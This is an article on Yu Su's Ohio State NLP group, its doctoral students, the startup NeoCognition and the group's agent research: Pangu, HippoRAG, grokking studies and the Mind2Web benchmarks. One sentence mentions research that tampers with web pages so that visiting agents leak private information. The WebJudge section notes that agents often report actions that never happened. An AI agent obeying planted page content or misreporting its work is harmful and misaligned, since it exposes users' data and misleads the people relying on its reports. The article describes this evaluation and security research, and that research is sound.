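# Yu Su's students and their influence on language-agent research

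## The Ohio State group, its students and where they went

Yu Su is a computer scientist at Ohio State University, where he and his colleague Huan Sun direct the OSU NLP Group. The group studies natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and is best known for its work on language agents. These are AI systems that reason and communicate in language while acting in an environment, such as a website, a database or a simulated house. They are usually built on language models, which are neural networks that are trained to predict text and can also answer questions and write code or plans. Much of the group's research concerns grounding, which means linking words to the right things in the agent's environment, such as the word "checkout" to a particular button on a page. The group has also produced several widely used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of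 tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems.

Doctoral students led most of this work, and some of them have since taken it into industry. Accounts of the group tend to wrongly credit all of it to Su, which affects any judgement of his influence.

### One group, two professors

Su studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and received his doctorate from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2018. Much of his research there dealt with systems that turn an ordinary question into a query that a database or web service can execute. This is a grounding problem, though the researchers did not yet call these systems agents. According to his homepage, he joined Microsoft Semantic Machines, a conversational AI team in Berkeley, in October 2018 and started as an assistant professor at Ohio State in January 2020. According to his profile on the peer-review site OpenReview,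 he also remained a senior researcher at Microsoft until 2024 and became an associate professor at Ohio State in 2025.

Sun also has a doctorate from Santa Barbara and is a tenured associate professor in the same department as Su. She describes her research as evaluating language agents rigorously and making them more capable and safer. Part of this research involves attacking agents, as in one project that tampers with the web pages an agent visits so that the agent leaks private information.

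Su and Sun co-direct the group, but each has their own students, and the two sets of students often work together. Sun is an author of 13 of the 35 papers from 2023 and 2024 on Su's publication list, which stops in late 2024. The two professors also run larger projects together. In 2022 an Ohio State team called TacoBot came third in Amazon's first Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge, a contest for voice assistants that help a person through a task. Sun calls TacoBot her team, Su calls it "our OSU team", and both are authors of the technical report, along with nine team members.

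However, the merger is not complete. Ziru Chen, one of the students, gives his affiliation on his homepage as "OSU SunLab", while others write "OSU NLP Group".

### Who advised whom

Eight doctoral students are most often associated with Su. He advised Yu Gu, Boyuan Zheng, Kai Zhang, Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and Chan Hee Song, and he and Sun advise Boyu Gou together. Boshi Wang and Ziru Chen are Sun's students, not Su's.

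The evidence comes from the students' own writing. In a CV dated March 2025, Gu names Su as his adviser at Ohio State, where he arrived in August 2019 with a master's degree from Nanjing University. Three others also name only Su: Zheng, who came from Johns Hopkins University in 2023; Zhang, who started in 2022; and Jiménez Gutiérrez (2025), who started in 2019 after three years at the medical-AI company Mendel AI. Song also writes that Su advised his doctorate. Gou, a student since August 2023, describes himself as co-advised by Su and Sun. Wang, who began in 2021, names Sun, and Sun counts Wang among "my students" in a list of departmental research awards. Chen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists Sun as the only adviser.

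The confusion most likely comes from joint authorship. Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark for agents that carry out tasks on websites, is one of the group's best-known papers. Its eight authors include Gu and Zheng from Su's side, Wang from Sun's, and both professors. The first author, Xiang Deng, took his doctorate with Sun. But Su is listed last, where computer scientists usually put the senior researcher, so a reader who knows the convention would naturally take Deng for Su's student. On papers that Wang or Chen led with both professors, Sun tends to come last and Su just before her. Name order is therefore some help in identifying a student's adviser, but it is misleading for Mind2Web.

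Some students published with the other group's adviser and without their own. In 2024 Wang published a study of how language models can learn to use software tools through simulated trial and error, with Su as the last author and without Sun. The other co-authors were Hao Fang, Jason Eisner and Benjamin Van Durme, who had written a paper with Su in 2022. Wang had spent the summer of 2023 as an intern at Semantic Machines. The study probably grew out of that internship, in which case it has more to do with Su's job at Microsoft than with his laboratory in Columbus. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Su's student, co-wrote two papers on clinical text in 2020 with Sun and without Su.

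Co-authorship on the largest collaborations does not show who advised whom. Mind2Web 2, a 2025 benchmark for agents that search the web at length, has 26 authors, including six of the eight students.

The table lists each student's adviser and the work most closely associated with the student. The last column gives the date of the latest evidence, which in several cases is old.

| Student | Adviser | Main work | Latest known position |
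|---|---|---|---|
| Yu Gu | Su | Pangu, a method for grounding language models; Mind2Web | Co-founder of NeoCognition (from 2025) |
| Boyuan Zheng | Su | SeeAct, a web agent that uses images of the page | Doctoral student, Ohio State (2025) |
| Kai Zhang | Su | TravelPlanner, a planning benchmark; MagicBrush, a dataset for image editing | Doctoral student, Ohio State (January 2025) |
| Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez | Su | HippoRAG, a long-term memory for language models | Doctoral student, Ohio State (early 2025) |
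| Chan Hee Song | Su | LLM-Planner, for agents in simulated homes; RoboSpatial, for robots | Senior Deep Learning Engineer, NVIDIA (February 2026) |
| Boyu Gou | Su and Sun | UGround, for finding items on a screen; Mind2Web 2 | Doctoral student, Ohio State, and intern at NeoCognition (undated, 2025 or later) |
| Boshi Wang | Sun | A study of how models combine stored facts without written steps | Doctoral student, Ohio State (2025) |
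| Ziru Chen | Sun | ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis | Doctoral student, Ohio State (April 2025; due to finish May 2027) |

### Later careers

Only Gu and Song are publicly recorded as having left the university for jobs elsewhere. According to his OpenReview profile, Gu ended his doctoral study and started work as a co-founder of NeoCognition in 2025.

Song describes himself on his homepage as a Senior Deep Learning Engineer at NVIDIA, the chip company, where he works on vision-language models for robots and other physical machines. This comes from a mirrored copy of the page with news up to February 2026. NVIDIA Research's author page for Chan Hee Song lists two of his papers, which fits his account but does not confirm it, because he was also an intern at NVIDIA in the summer of 2024 and did part of the RoboSpatial work there.

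It is unclear whether Kai Zhang joined NeoCognition. He had worked closely with Gu, and his homepage lists the two of them and two other students as equal contributors to a paper on web agents that predict what an action will do before they take it. No reliable source lists him at the company. His homepage does not mention it, but the latest news there is from January 2025, more than a year before NeoCognition announced itself, so the omission is very weak evidence that he did not join. In his 2024 CV, Zhang expected to finish his doctorate in May 2026.

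Ohio State is also the last known affiliation for Zheng and Jiménez Gutiérrez. Zheng's CV is from about 2024. His entry in dblp, the main computer science bibliography, is listed as *Boyuan Zheng 0001*; it still places him at Ohio State and includes a paper from 2025. Jiménez Gutiérrez expected to graduate in July 2025, and no reliable page lists a position after that date. Either may well have moved on by now.

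Wang was a fourth-year student when he last added news to his page, in October 2024. Sun's page lists his 2025 research award. Her alumni list includes undergraduates who left in 2025 but does not include Wang among the doctoral alumni, which suggests that he was still enrolled when she last revised it. No later position is on record for him.

Chen is the easiest of the remaining students to locate. He planned to intern with Microsoft's generative AI group in summer 2025 and graduate in May 2027, and he holds a university fellowship for 2026–2027. Unless those plans changed, he is still in Columbus.

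Six of the eight have no known job after the doctorate, in some cases, such as Gou's, because the student has not finished. So far, only a few careers could support the claim that Su's students have spread his ideas through the industry. Sun's alumni are better documented because she publishes their first jobs. Deng went to Google in 2023, Xiang Yue to a postdoctoral post at Carnegie Mellon University the same year, and Lingbo Mo to Amazon's AWS AI Lab in 2024. All three had written papers with Su, so they are part of the group's reach, although they were not his students.

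### NeoCognition

The group's clearest link to industry is NeoCognition, which Su founded with Gu and Deng and leads as chief executive. Gu is a former student of Su's and Deng of Sun's, so the company draws on both sides of the group. All three founders co-wrote Mind2Web, according to *NeoCognition* (2026), a profile of the company by the conference organiser AI Engineer.

Gu's profile and The Next Web's article *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience* suggest that the company began in 2025. Su said he at first resisted pressure from venture capitalists to commercialise his research, but changed his mind when he concluded that the underlying models had become good enough for agents that adapt to a particular user. NeoCognition says it aims to build agents that become specialists by learning how a given workplace operates. It intends to sell them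 mainly to businesses, including established software companies that would build them into their own products.

NeoCognition (2026) launched publicly on 21 April 2026 and announced a $40 million seed round. Cambium Capital and Walden Catalyst Ventures co-led the round. Vista Equity Partners also took part, and The Next Web noted that Vista's large portfolio of business software firms could give NeoCognition a direct route to customers. The individual backers and advisers include Intel chief executive Lip-Bu Tan, Databricks co-founder Ion Stoica, and the AI researchers Dawn Song, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Luke Zettlemoyer. Zettlemoyer had already co-written a 2023 paper with Wang, Deng and Sun. Tan praised the breadth of the team's research in the announcement, but he is also the founding managing partner of Walden Catalyst, so he has a financial interest in the company.

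At that point the company had roughly 15 employees, most of them with doctorates, and no public product. It had published little about its technical approach. The investors were therefore paying mostly for the founders' research record. NeoCognition's announcement attributed three works to Su's team: Mind2Web, SeeAct and MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions that mix text and images. It did not mention Sun, who co-wrote all three papers and describes herself as having led or co-led Mind2Web and SeeAct. Deng, the first author on Mind2Web, and Yue, the first author on MMMU, were both her doctoral students. Su also has a strong claim to a share of the credit, as last author on Mind2Web and SeeAct and a corresponding author on MMMU. The wording is fair enough if "team" means the whole OSU NLP Group, but a reader who did not know the group would think it had only one professor.

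NeoCognition also said the team was working on agents based on language models "well before the ChatGPT moment". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and on OpenReview both Su and Gu date their expertise in language agents from 2022, so by their own account they had a head start of some months.

There has been little news since. Simplify's *NeoCognition*, a jobs-site profile and not a strong source, mentions a 1 June 2026 report on the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the same $40 million. In August the company was advertising four jobs in Palo Alto, where it is headquartered. Simplify lists 11 to 50 staff, a range too wide to show whether the company has grown since April, and no second round of funding.

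Su has kept his professorship while running the company. Gou, whose doctorate he co-supervises, is an intern there, working on agents that improve themselves.

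## What the students built: planning, memory and reasoning

Before he co-founded NeoCognition, Yu Gu worked on turning ordinary questions into queries that a database can execute, a problem Su had studied for his own doctorate. Language models often fail at this because the query must follow the grammar of a formal language and use the exact names in the database. Gu's solution was a method that doesn't require the model to write the query.

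### Pangu

Gu, Deng and Su (2022), in *Don't Generate, Discriminate*, divided the job between a conventional program and a language model. The program explores the database and proposes plans, which are queries or parts of queries, and the model scores how well each plan fits the question. The program builds plans only from items it has found in the database, so the database can execute every plan the model scores. They named the system Pangu, after the figure in Chinese mythology who separated heaven and earth.

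They tested Pangu on knowledge bases, which store facts as links between entities. One test question asks which software belongs to both the "continuous integration" and "build automation" genres. A separate tool first finds the entities in the question, here the two genres. The program looks up the relations attached to them and forms every valid short plan, such as "software whose genre is build automation". The model scores these plans, and Pangu keeps the best few. The program then runs those to see what they return, extends them by a step, for example by intersecting two lists, and returns the longer plans to the model for scoring. The search stops when none of the longer plans scores higher than the best plan so far. Pangu got this question right, while ArcaneQA, an earlier system by Gu and Su in which the model writes the query piece by piece, left out one of the genres.

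Pangu achieved an F1 score of 81.7 on GrailQA, the largest of their three benchmarks, against 78.7 for the best earlier system. F1 penalises both missing and wrong answers. Pangu's lead was larger on subject areas absent from the training data, where it scored 78.5 and the best earlier system scored 73.9. It was slightly behind on questions that resembled the training data. Gu and colleagues argue that judging whether a plan fits a question transfers better than writing plans, which tends to reproduce structures seen in training.

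Gu and Su had helped build GrailQA, and Su had earlier helped build GraphQ. On WebQSP, the only one of the three benchmarks from outside the group, Pangu led by less than one point (79.6 against 78.8), although WebQSP also has few of the unfamiliar questions that suit Pangu. Because the model has to score every candidate, Pangu also took about twice as long as ArcaneQA and used about twice the memory.

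### How good the judge has to be

Pangu depends on the model being a good judge of plans, and Ziru Chen examined how good it needs to be. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compares re-ranking, where a model writes several complete answers and a judge picks one, with tree search, which builds an answer step by step and keeps extending the most promising partial version. The paper counts Pangu as tree search. Chen and colleagues used the known correct answers to simulate judges of different accuracy on database queries and mathematics problems. Tree search needed a judge that was right at least 90% of the time to improve much on re-ranking. GPT-4 Turbo, the best real judge they tested, could tell a correct database query from a wrong one only about 76% of the time. With real judges, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking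 for almost no gain.

This result is stronger evidence against tree search in general than against Pangu. Chen's judges had to evaluate faulty programs, which Pangu removes before the model evaluates them. When Chen and colleagues gave the judges information from running the programs, accuracy on database queries rose by up to 30 points. The models also date from 2023, and better judges would reach the threshold more often. The threshold is the more lasting finding, and the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) cites the study.

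Tree search has a further problem on the web, where an agent cannot go back and try another branch after submitting an order. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer, which uses a language model as a world model to predict what an action will lead to. For each possible click or entry, the model describes the likely result, a second prompt scores it, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring action. On 100 tasks on live websites, this raised the success rate from 26% to 37%. In a simulated environment where backtracking is possible, WebDreamer scored 23.6%, slightly below tree search at 26.2%, but was four to five times faster. Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking one ahead, because the model began to generate actions that the predicted page did not offer.

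### Tests of planning, and agents beyond the web

Kai Zhang's best-known work is *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of planning. Zhang shared first authorship with Jian Xie, an intern from Fudan University. The test consists of 1,225 travel requests, and agents have six tools for searching about four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and other details. A plan passes only if it meets every condition, including the traveller's budget and common-sense rules such as not repeating a restaurant. GPT-4 Turbo passed 0.6% of the time, and 4.4% when the researchers supplied the necessary information. These scores are from early 2024 and don't show what current agents can do.

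*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), which introduces a newer benchmark, criticises travel tests for ignoring preferences that emerge only in conversation and for not checking whether agents recognise the limits of what they can do. Both criticisms apply to TravelPlanner, where each request is complete from the start and has at least one workable plan.

Zhang returned to the benchmark in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), which trains agents on the results of their own actions as well as on expert demonstrations. One of its two methods teaches the model to predict those results, such as a flight using up $474 of a $1,700 budget. WebDreamer makes such predictions while the agent works, whereas this method uses them to train the agent.

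Chan Hee Song worked on agents in physical or simulated spaces. In *LLM-Planner* (2022), a language model drafts a high-level plan for a household task from a handful of examples and revises it based on what the agent perceives. *RoboSpatial* (2024) is a dataset of images and 3D scenes for teaching models spatial relations. Models trained on it could handle relations that were not in their training data and work out whose point of view a phrase such as "to the left of" assumes. Song and his co-authors also tested the models on a real robot.

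Chen's other main work is *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for scientific data analysis that tests whether agents can write programs for research tasks. Nine students collected the tasks, and nine subject specialists checked them. Chen led the project and Sun conceived the research problem, so Su, one of two senior authors, had a smaller role than his place on the author list might suggest.

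### HippoRAG

Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez worked on memory. It is hard to add knowledge to a language model reliably after training, so most systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Ordinary retrieval compares each passage with the question separately, so it can fail when the answer depends on several passages, none of which looks especially relevant by itself.

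*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of looking for a Stanford professor who works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. One passage might place Thomas Südhof at Stanford and another might describe his Alzheimer's research. Each matches half of the question, but so do passages about potentially thousands of other Stanford professors and Alzheimer's researchers.

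HippoRAG uses a language model to read every passage in advance and extract facts in three parts, such as "Thomas Südhof – works at – Stanford". These facts form a graph, with people, places and concepts as nodes and the relations as links. The system also links nodes with similar meanings, so that two names for the same disease are connected. The facts about Südhof from different passages are all linked to his node.

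The model picks out "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's" from the question, and HippoRAG finds their nodes. It then runs Personalized PageRank, a version of the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. The algorithm works like a walker who starts at one of these two nodes and follows links at random, with a 50% chance at each step of jumping back to a starting node. The walker spends more time at nodes near both starting points, including Südhof's. HippoRAG scores each passage by adding up the probabilities of finding the walker at the nodes the passage mentions, then gives the highest-scoring passages to the model. A starting node that appears in fewer passages gets more weight, because a rare term narrows the search more than a common one.

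HippoRAG ranked Südhof first. ColBERTv2, a strong conventional retriever, returned three other professors, and so did IRCoT, a method that searches repeatedly and reasons between searches. This is one of only a few such questions the researchers built by hand, so it illustrates the idea more than it proves it.

The larger tests used questions that require facts from more than one passage. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, HippoRAG found 89.1% of the necessary passages in its top five results, compared with 68.2% for ColBERTv2. Jiménez Gutiérrez and his co-authors attribute part of this gain to the dataset's focus on named entities, which suits their method. On MuSiQue the gain was much smaller, from 49.2% to 51.9%, and on HotpotQA HippoRAG did slightly worse than ColBERTv2. HippoRAG had a more consistent advantage in cost and speed, roughly matching IRCoT while being 10 to 30 times cheaper and 6 to 13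 times faster at answering.

The group later found a more serious weakness in HippoRAG. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared it with a newer conventional retriever, NV-Embed-v2, on a wider range of questions. HippoRAG did worse overall, even on simple factual questions. It had reduced both questions and documents largely to names and short phrases, losing the context around them.

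HippoRAG 2 improves on the first version in three ways. It adds whole passages to the graph as nodes, so that the walk can use their full content. It compares the entire question with the extracted facts, instead of matching only names. It also uses a language model to discard irrelevant facts before the walk begins. The table gives F1 scores for the final answers, all with the same language model reading the passages.

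| Benchmark | What it tests | NV-Embed-v2 | HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Simple facts | 61.9 | 55.3 | 63.3 |
| MuSiQue | Combining passages | 45.7 | 35.1 | 48.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Combining passages | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | Combining passages | 75.3 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| NarrativeQA | Understanding long stories | 25.7 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | | 57.0 | 53.1 | 59.8 |

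Most of the improvement came from matching the whole question. When the researchers went back to matching names, the share of necessary passages in the top five fell from 87.1% to 74.6% on average across three benchmarks. Removing the filter lowered the share by less than one point. HippoRAG 2 is therefore a safer replacement for ordinary retrieval than its predecessor, though its advantage is large only on some questions that combine passages. Work on memory still refers to both versions. One example is *MeMo* (2026), which explores using a model itself as the memory.

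### Grokking and implicit reasoning

Boshi Wang, Sun's student, studied whether a model can reason implicitly, meaning that it combines facts stored in its weights without writing out the intermediate steps. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on invented facts, which let the researchers control exactly what each network had seen.

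In the composition task, the network has to chain two facts. If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. In the comparison task, it has to compare two values, such as two people's ages, to determine who is younger. The training data contained all the basic facts and some of the conclusions that follow from them. Wang and his co-authors then tested the networks on new conclusions, some drawn from facts already used for other conclusions in training and others from facts the networks had learned but never had to combine.

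On composition, the network fitted its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had got at most 9.2% of the new conclusions from familiar facts right. It seemed to have memorised the examples. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. With isolated facts, however, accuracy was still zero after two million steps. The network trained on comparison also needed long training, but it then succeeded even with isolated facts.

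To find out why, the researchers traced the computation inside the networks. They translated each intermediate state into the words it most resembled, and swapped individual states for ones from a different input to see whether the answer changed. In the composition network, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce "Michelle", and the upper layers look up her year of birth. The second fact must therefore be stored in the upper layers, but training stores a fact there only if it has served as the second step of some conclusion, which an isolated fact never has. The comparison network looks up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and uses the upper layers only to compare them. It needs just one copy of each fact, so isolated facts work as well as any others.

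The same analysis suggests why grokking happens. Suppose there are *N* basic facts and the training data includes φ conclusions for each. Memorising everything means storing about (1 + φ)*N* items, whereas the two-stage circuit needs at most 2*N*. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which slowly favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this account, a higher φ made grokking faster, while adding more data at the same φ made no difference. Earlier researchers had thought the amount of data was the deciding factor. The account also suggests a remedy for composition. When the team made layers share weights, so that upper layers could use facts stored lower down, performance on isolated facts improved.

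Wang and colleagues also built a harder comparison task, in which the network had to find connecting facts among thousands. A small grokked transformer scored 99.3%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3%, slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The small transformer had an advantage because it had trained at length on those facts. The result shows what knowledge stored in weights can do in principle, but not that a general-purpose model could acquire the same skill from ordinary text.

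Other researchers have since taken up that question. In 2025, Roman Abramov, Felix Steinbauer and Gjergji Kasneci published a paper on using extra generated data to produce grokking in real-world reasoning. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which cites their work, examines whether the circuits formed by grokking transfer to other uses.

Wang and Sun (2025) then studied a simpler failure, the reversal curse. A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often cannot say who Mary Stone's husband is. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, they found that standard transformers could learn to reverse facts when each person had their own single internal symbol. When the same people had two-part names, as in ordinary text, accuracy was 0.0%. The difficulty therefore lies in connecting names to stable concepts, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

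They propose two causes. First, the network represents Mary Stone differently when it reads her name and when it predicts it, so it does not connect what it learns in the two cases. Second, people with similar names interfere with each other. If *a* and *b* are the network's representations of two people, one training step changes *a* by

Δ*a* = −η‖α‖² ∂*L*/∂*a* − η(αᵀβ) ∂*L*/∂*b*

where *L* is the training error, η is the step size, and α and β are the patterns of activity that the two names produce. The first term is what the network should learn about *a*. The second is interference from *b*, and it vanishes only when the two patterns do not overlap.

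Wang and Sun addressed the first cause by having the network predict a person's internal representation instead of their name. This made reversal possible, although performance got worse in deeper networks and when more people shared a name. Adding memory layers that keep the representations separate helped considerably. Both fixes depend on the researchers' knowledge of the task. They had to specify where in the network the concepts were, and the memory layers were built on the assumption that each name refers to a different thing. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the layers would hinder learning when one thing has several names, as is common in ordinary language.

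## How Mind2Web tests web agents and how the method spread

In Pangu, a language model chooses among valid options instead of writing an answer from scratch. Six months later the group applied the same idea to websites. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark for web agents, which click, type and select on websites. The group wanted to test for a "generalist" agent that could follow a plain instruction on any website, including sites it had never seen.

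### Recording the tasks

Mind2Web consists of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. The researchers chose popular US sites from 31 domains within travel, shopping, services, entertainment and information. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then proposed tasks and demonstrated them. They could use sample tasks generated by ChatGPT for inspiration but were not allowed to copy them. Each task states only a goal, such as finding out tomorrow's weather in New York, and the agent must work out the steps.

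The workers recorded their actions with a tool. At each step they clicked an item on the page, and the tool held back the click until they had chosen whether to click the item, type in it or select an option from it. The tool then carried out the action and saved the page. For actions that would affect other people, such as scheduling an appointment, it recorded the click without executing it. The researchers checked all 2,411 recordings, discarded 61 and reworded 390 task descriptions. The average task took 7.3 actions, and the average page contained 1,135 elements, such as buttons, links and text fields.

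Deng and colleagues set aside 1,009 tasks for training and divided the rest into three test sets. The first has 252 new tasks on familiar websites, the second 177 tasks on new websites in familiar domains, and the third 912 tasks from information and service sites, two domains absent from the training data. Their best model got 52.0% of steps right on familiar websites, 38.9% on new websites and 39.6% in new domains, so an unfamiliar subject added no difficulty to that of an unfamiliar site layout.

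The score for familiar websites may be too high. *AdaptAgent* (2024), a study of how agents learn from a few human demonstrations, found very similarly worded tasks in the training data and the first test set, and changed the split to reduce the overlap.

### The baseline and its scores

Most web pages were too long for the language models of 2023, so the researchers built a two-stage baseline called MindAct. A small model first scores every element on the page against the task and the actions so far, and keeps the best 50. The correct element is among them 85% to 89% of the time. A larger model then picks one element or "none" from each group of five candidates. It repeats this with the chosen elements until one is left, and also chooses the action to perform on it.

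Deng and colleagues cite Pangu as a reason for using multiple choice in MindAct. Having a model choose its target element from a list, instead of writing it out, raised the share of steps it got right on familiar websites from 17.5% to 41.0%.

The benchmark has four scores:

- **Element accuracy** is the share of steps where the agent picks an acceptable element.
- **Operation F1** measures how closely the predicted action, including any typed text, matches the recorded one.
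- **Step success** requires both the element and the action to be right.
- **Success rate** is the share of tasks in which every step is right.

At each step the agent receives the correct history, even if it made a mistake earlier.

The best MindAct model had a step success rate of 52.0% on familiar websites. If every task took 7.3 steps and each step had an independent 52% chance of success, the agent would complete about 0.8% of tasks (0.52^7.3 ≈ 0.008). The reported task success rate is 5.2%, more than six times as high.

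The main reason is that tasks differ in length and difficulty. At 52% per step, an agent would complete a three-step task 14% of the time and a twelve-step task only 0.04% of the time. With equal numbers of each, it would complete about 7% of tasks, compared with 0.7% if every task had the average length of 7.5 steps. Successful steps probably also cluster, because an agent that can handle one page of a simple site is likely to handle the next. Step success therefore doesn't reliably predict how many tasks an agent can finish. A smaller MindAct model got fewer steps right (50.3%) but completed more tasks (7.1%).

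### Was Mind2Web the first of its kind?

Several tests of web agents preceded Mind2Web, which Sun has described as the first benchmark of its kind. MiniWoB++ had 100 simplified pages with an average of 28 elements, and WebShop had about 12,000 shopping tasks in a simulated online shop. RUSS already used real websites, with 80 tasks on 22 of them.

Deng and colleagues make the narrower claim that Mind2Web was the first dataset for generalist web agents. This is reasonable, because none of these earlier tests set high-level goals on such a range of real websites. WebArena, which followed shortly afterwards, uses copies of a few websites. It has less variety than Mind2Web, but agents can explore the copies and recover from mistakes, whereas on Mind2Web's saved pages they can only follow the recorded route.

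### From web code to screenshots

MindAct read only a page's HTML code, which is long and leaves out what images show. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced SeeAct, an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4V to interpret screenshots. The HTML of one example page came to 186,490 tokens (the units in which models process text), while an image of the page took only 1,445.

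SeeAct first describes the next action in words, for example clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. It then has to find that button on the page, a step called grounding. Zheng and colleagues tried three grounding methods: searching the HTML for the button's text and type, choosing from a list of elements, and choosing from numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot. The list worked best. With the boxes, GPT-4V often described the right element but gave the wrong number.

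To separate planning from grounding, the researchers also had people carry out the actions that SeeAct described. With this help, SeeAct completed 51.1% of tasks on live websites, compared with 13.3% for GPT-4 working from text alone. In the offline tests, the best automatic grounding was 20 to 30 points behind human grounding. Grounding was therefore a major bottleneck. Planning was also far from solved, since SeeAct failed almost half the live tasks even with human help.

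Zheng and colleagues also released Multimodal-Mind2Web, which pairs the saved pages with screenshots. Gou then led the work on UGround, a model trained to locate a described item directly on a screenshot. It is built for GUI agents, which operate software through its graphical interface as a person does. Commercial agents now work in a similar way. For example, GPT-5.4 can operate a browser from screenshots by clicking on coordinates, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026). This similarity does not show that OpenAI took the idea from Ohio State.

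### Testing on live websites

Mind2Web uses offline evaluation, which scores an agent's choices against recorded human actions on saved pages. An agent that takes a different but valid route gets no credit, a problem Deng and colleagues acknowledged. Online evaluation avoids this by letting the agent act on live websites and judging whether it completed the task. SeeAct was tested this way on a small scale, and *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a full online benchmark, Online-Mind2Web.

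Xue and colleagues were responding to surprisingly high scores on WebVoyager, another group's live test, where developers were reporting success rates of almost 90%. A language model had generated WebVoyager's tasks from modified Mind2Web tasks. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that only ran a Google search and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from their own benchmark.

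Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 websites. The researchers sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They kept 167 of the old tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from another live test and wrote 75 new ones.

Human judges then assessed six agents. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. Browser Use, whose developers had reported close to 90% on WebVoyager, scored 30.0%. The other three scored between 28.0% and 30.7%.

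This is good evidence that the earlier scores were too optimistic. But the paper goes too far when it says that many recent agents "underperform" SeeAct. SeeAct completed two to eight more tasks out of 300 than the three weakest agents, a difference that could easily be chance. Operator scored twice as high as SeeAct, so some of the progress was real.

Because human judging is slow, Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge, a model judge (a language model or agent that decides whether another agent succeeded). WebJudge lists the task's requirements, rates each screenshot for relevance, and judges the agent using the most relevant screenshots and the record of actions. It does not use the agent's final answer, because agents often report things that did not happen.

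Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge matched human verdicts 85.7% of the time. The success rates it gave agents differed from the human ones by only 3.8 points on average, because tasks it wrongly passed partly offset tasks it wrongly failed. Agreement was lower for the two strongest agents, at 82% to 84%.

### Judging long searches

Online-Mind2Web's tasks are short, and WebJudge can give only a pass or a fail. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers longer tasks, in which an agent searches many websites and writes an answer with citations. The researchers spent over 1,000 hours preparing 130 tasks. Many of the tasks have answers that change over time, so the researchers could not score them against a fixed answer.

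Each task has its own judge agent, which follows a tree of criteria. At the ends of the branches are simple yes-or-no checks, such as whether a cited page supports a stated price. The tree has 50 points of evaluation on average and 603 in the largest case. Some criteria are critical, and the score *s* of any point in the tree depends on those below it:

- If any critical criterion is not fully met, *s* = 0.
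- Otherwise, *s* is the average score of the non-critical criteria.
- If there are only critical criteria and all are met, *s* = 1.

Suppose a task is to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. An answer with three suitable pieces scores 0.6 if it is within budget and zero otherwise. Only a score of 1 counts as a success.

To test the judges, a person repeated 720 of their yes-or-no checks and disagreed with 35. The researchers reviewed these disagreements, attributed 27 to human error and seven to the judges, and reported 99% accuracy. That figure is somewhat generous, because one of the judges' developers did the review, and it did not cover checks where the person and the judge agreed but might both have been wrong. Before the review, agreement was 95%, which is well above WebJudge's, though the questions were much simpler.

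The best of the ten systems, OpenAI Deep Research, fully completed 28% of the tasks, compared with 54% for people. With partial credit, its average score was 0.54 and theirs was 0.79. It took about 8 minutes per task, while people took about 18. The comparison is approximate because the people did only 30 of the 120 tasks given to the systems. They also made careless mistakes. For example, one person listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as American.

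### Use outside Ohio State

Other researchers adopted Mind2Web quickly. AgentBench, a 2023 set of tests led from Tsinghua University, uses it for web browsing, but is not an independent example because Gu, Deng, Sun and Su co-authored it. *Synapse* (2023), a method for guiding agents with recorded examples, also used Mind2Web as a test. Mind2Web-Live adapted Mind2Web's tasks to live websites and checks whether agents reach certain pages or elements. The original test was still in use in May 2026, when Wizwand's list of published results, *Web Agent Navigation on Mind2Web OOD (test)*, gave 51.6% as the best step accuracy on one version of it.

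Other researchers have also used the group's agent, SeeAct, and its judge, WebJudge. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs its own tests, used SeeAct with ten models. On its page for *Online Mind2Web*, SeeAct with GPT-5 has the top result, 42.3%. The same model scored 32.0% in a different agent framework, so these results depend heavily on the software around the model. Princeton has stopped adding new models, and its list is now out of date. *OpAgent* (2026) used WebJudge as part of the reward signal for training a web agent.

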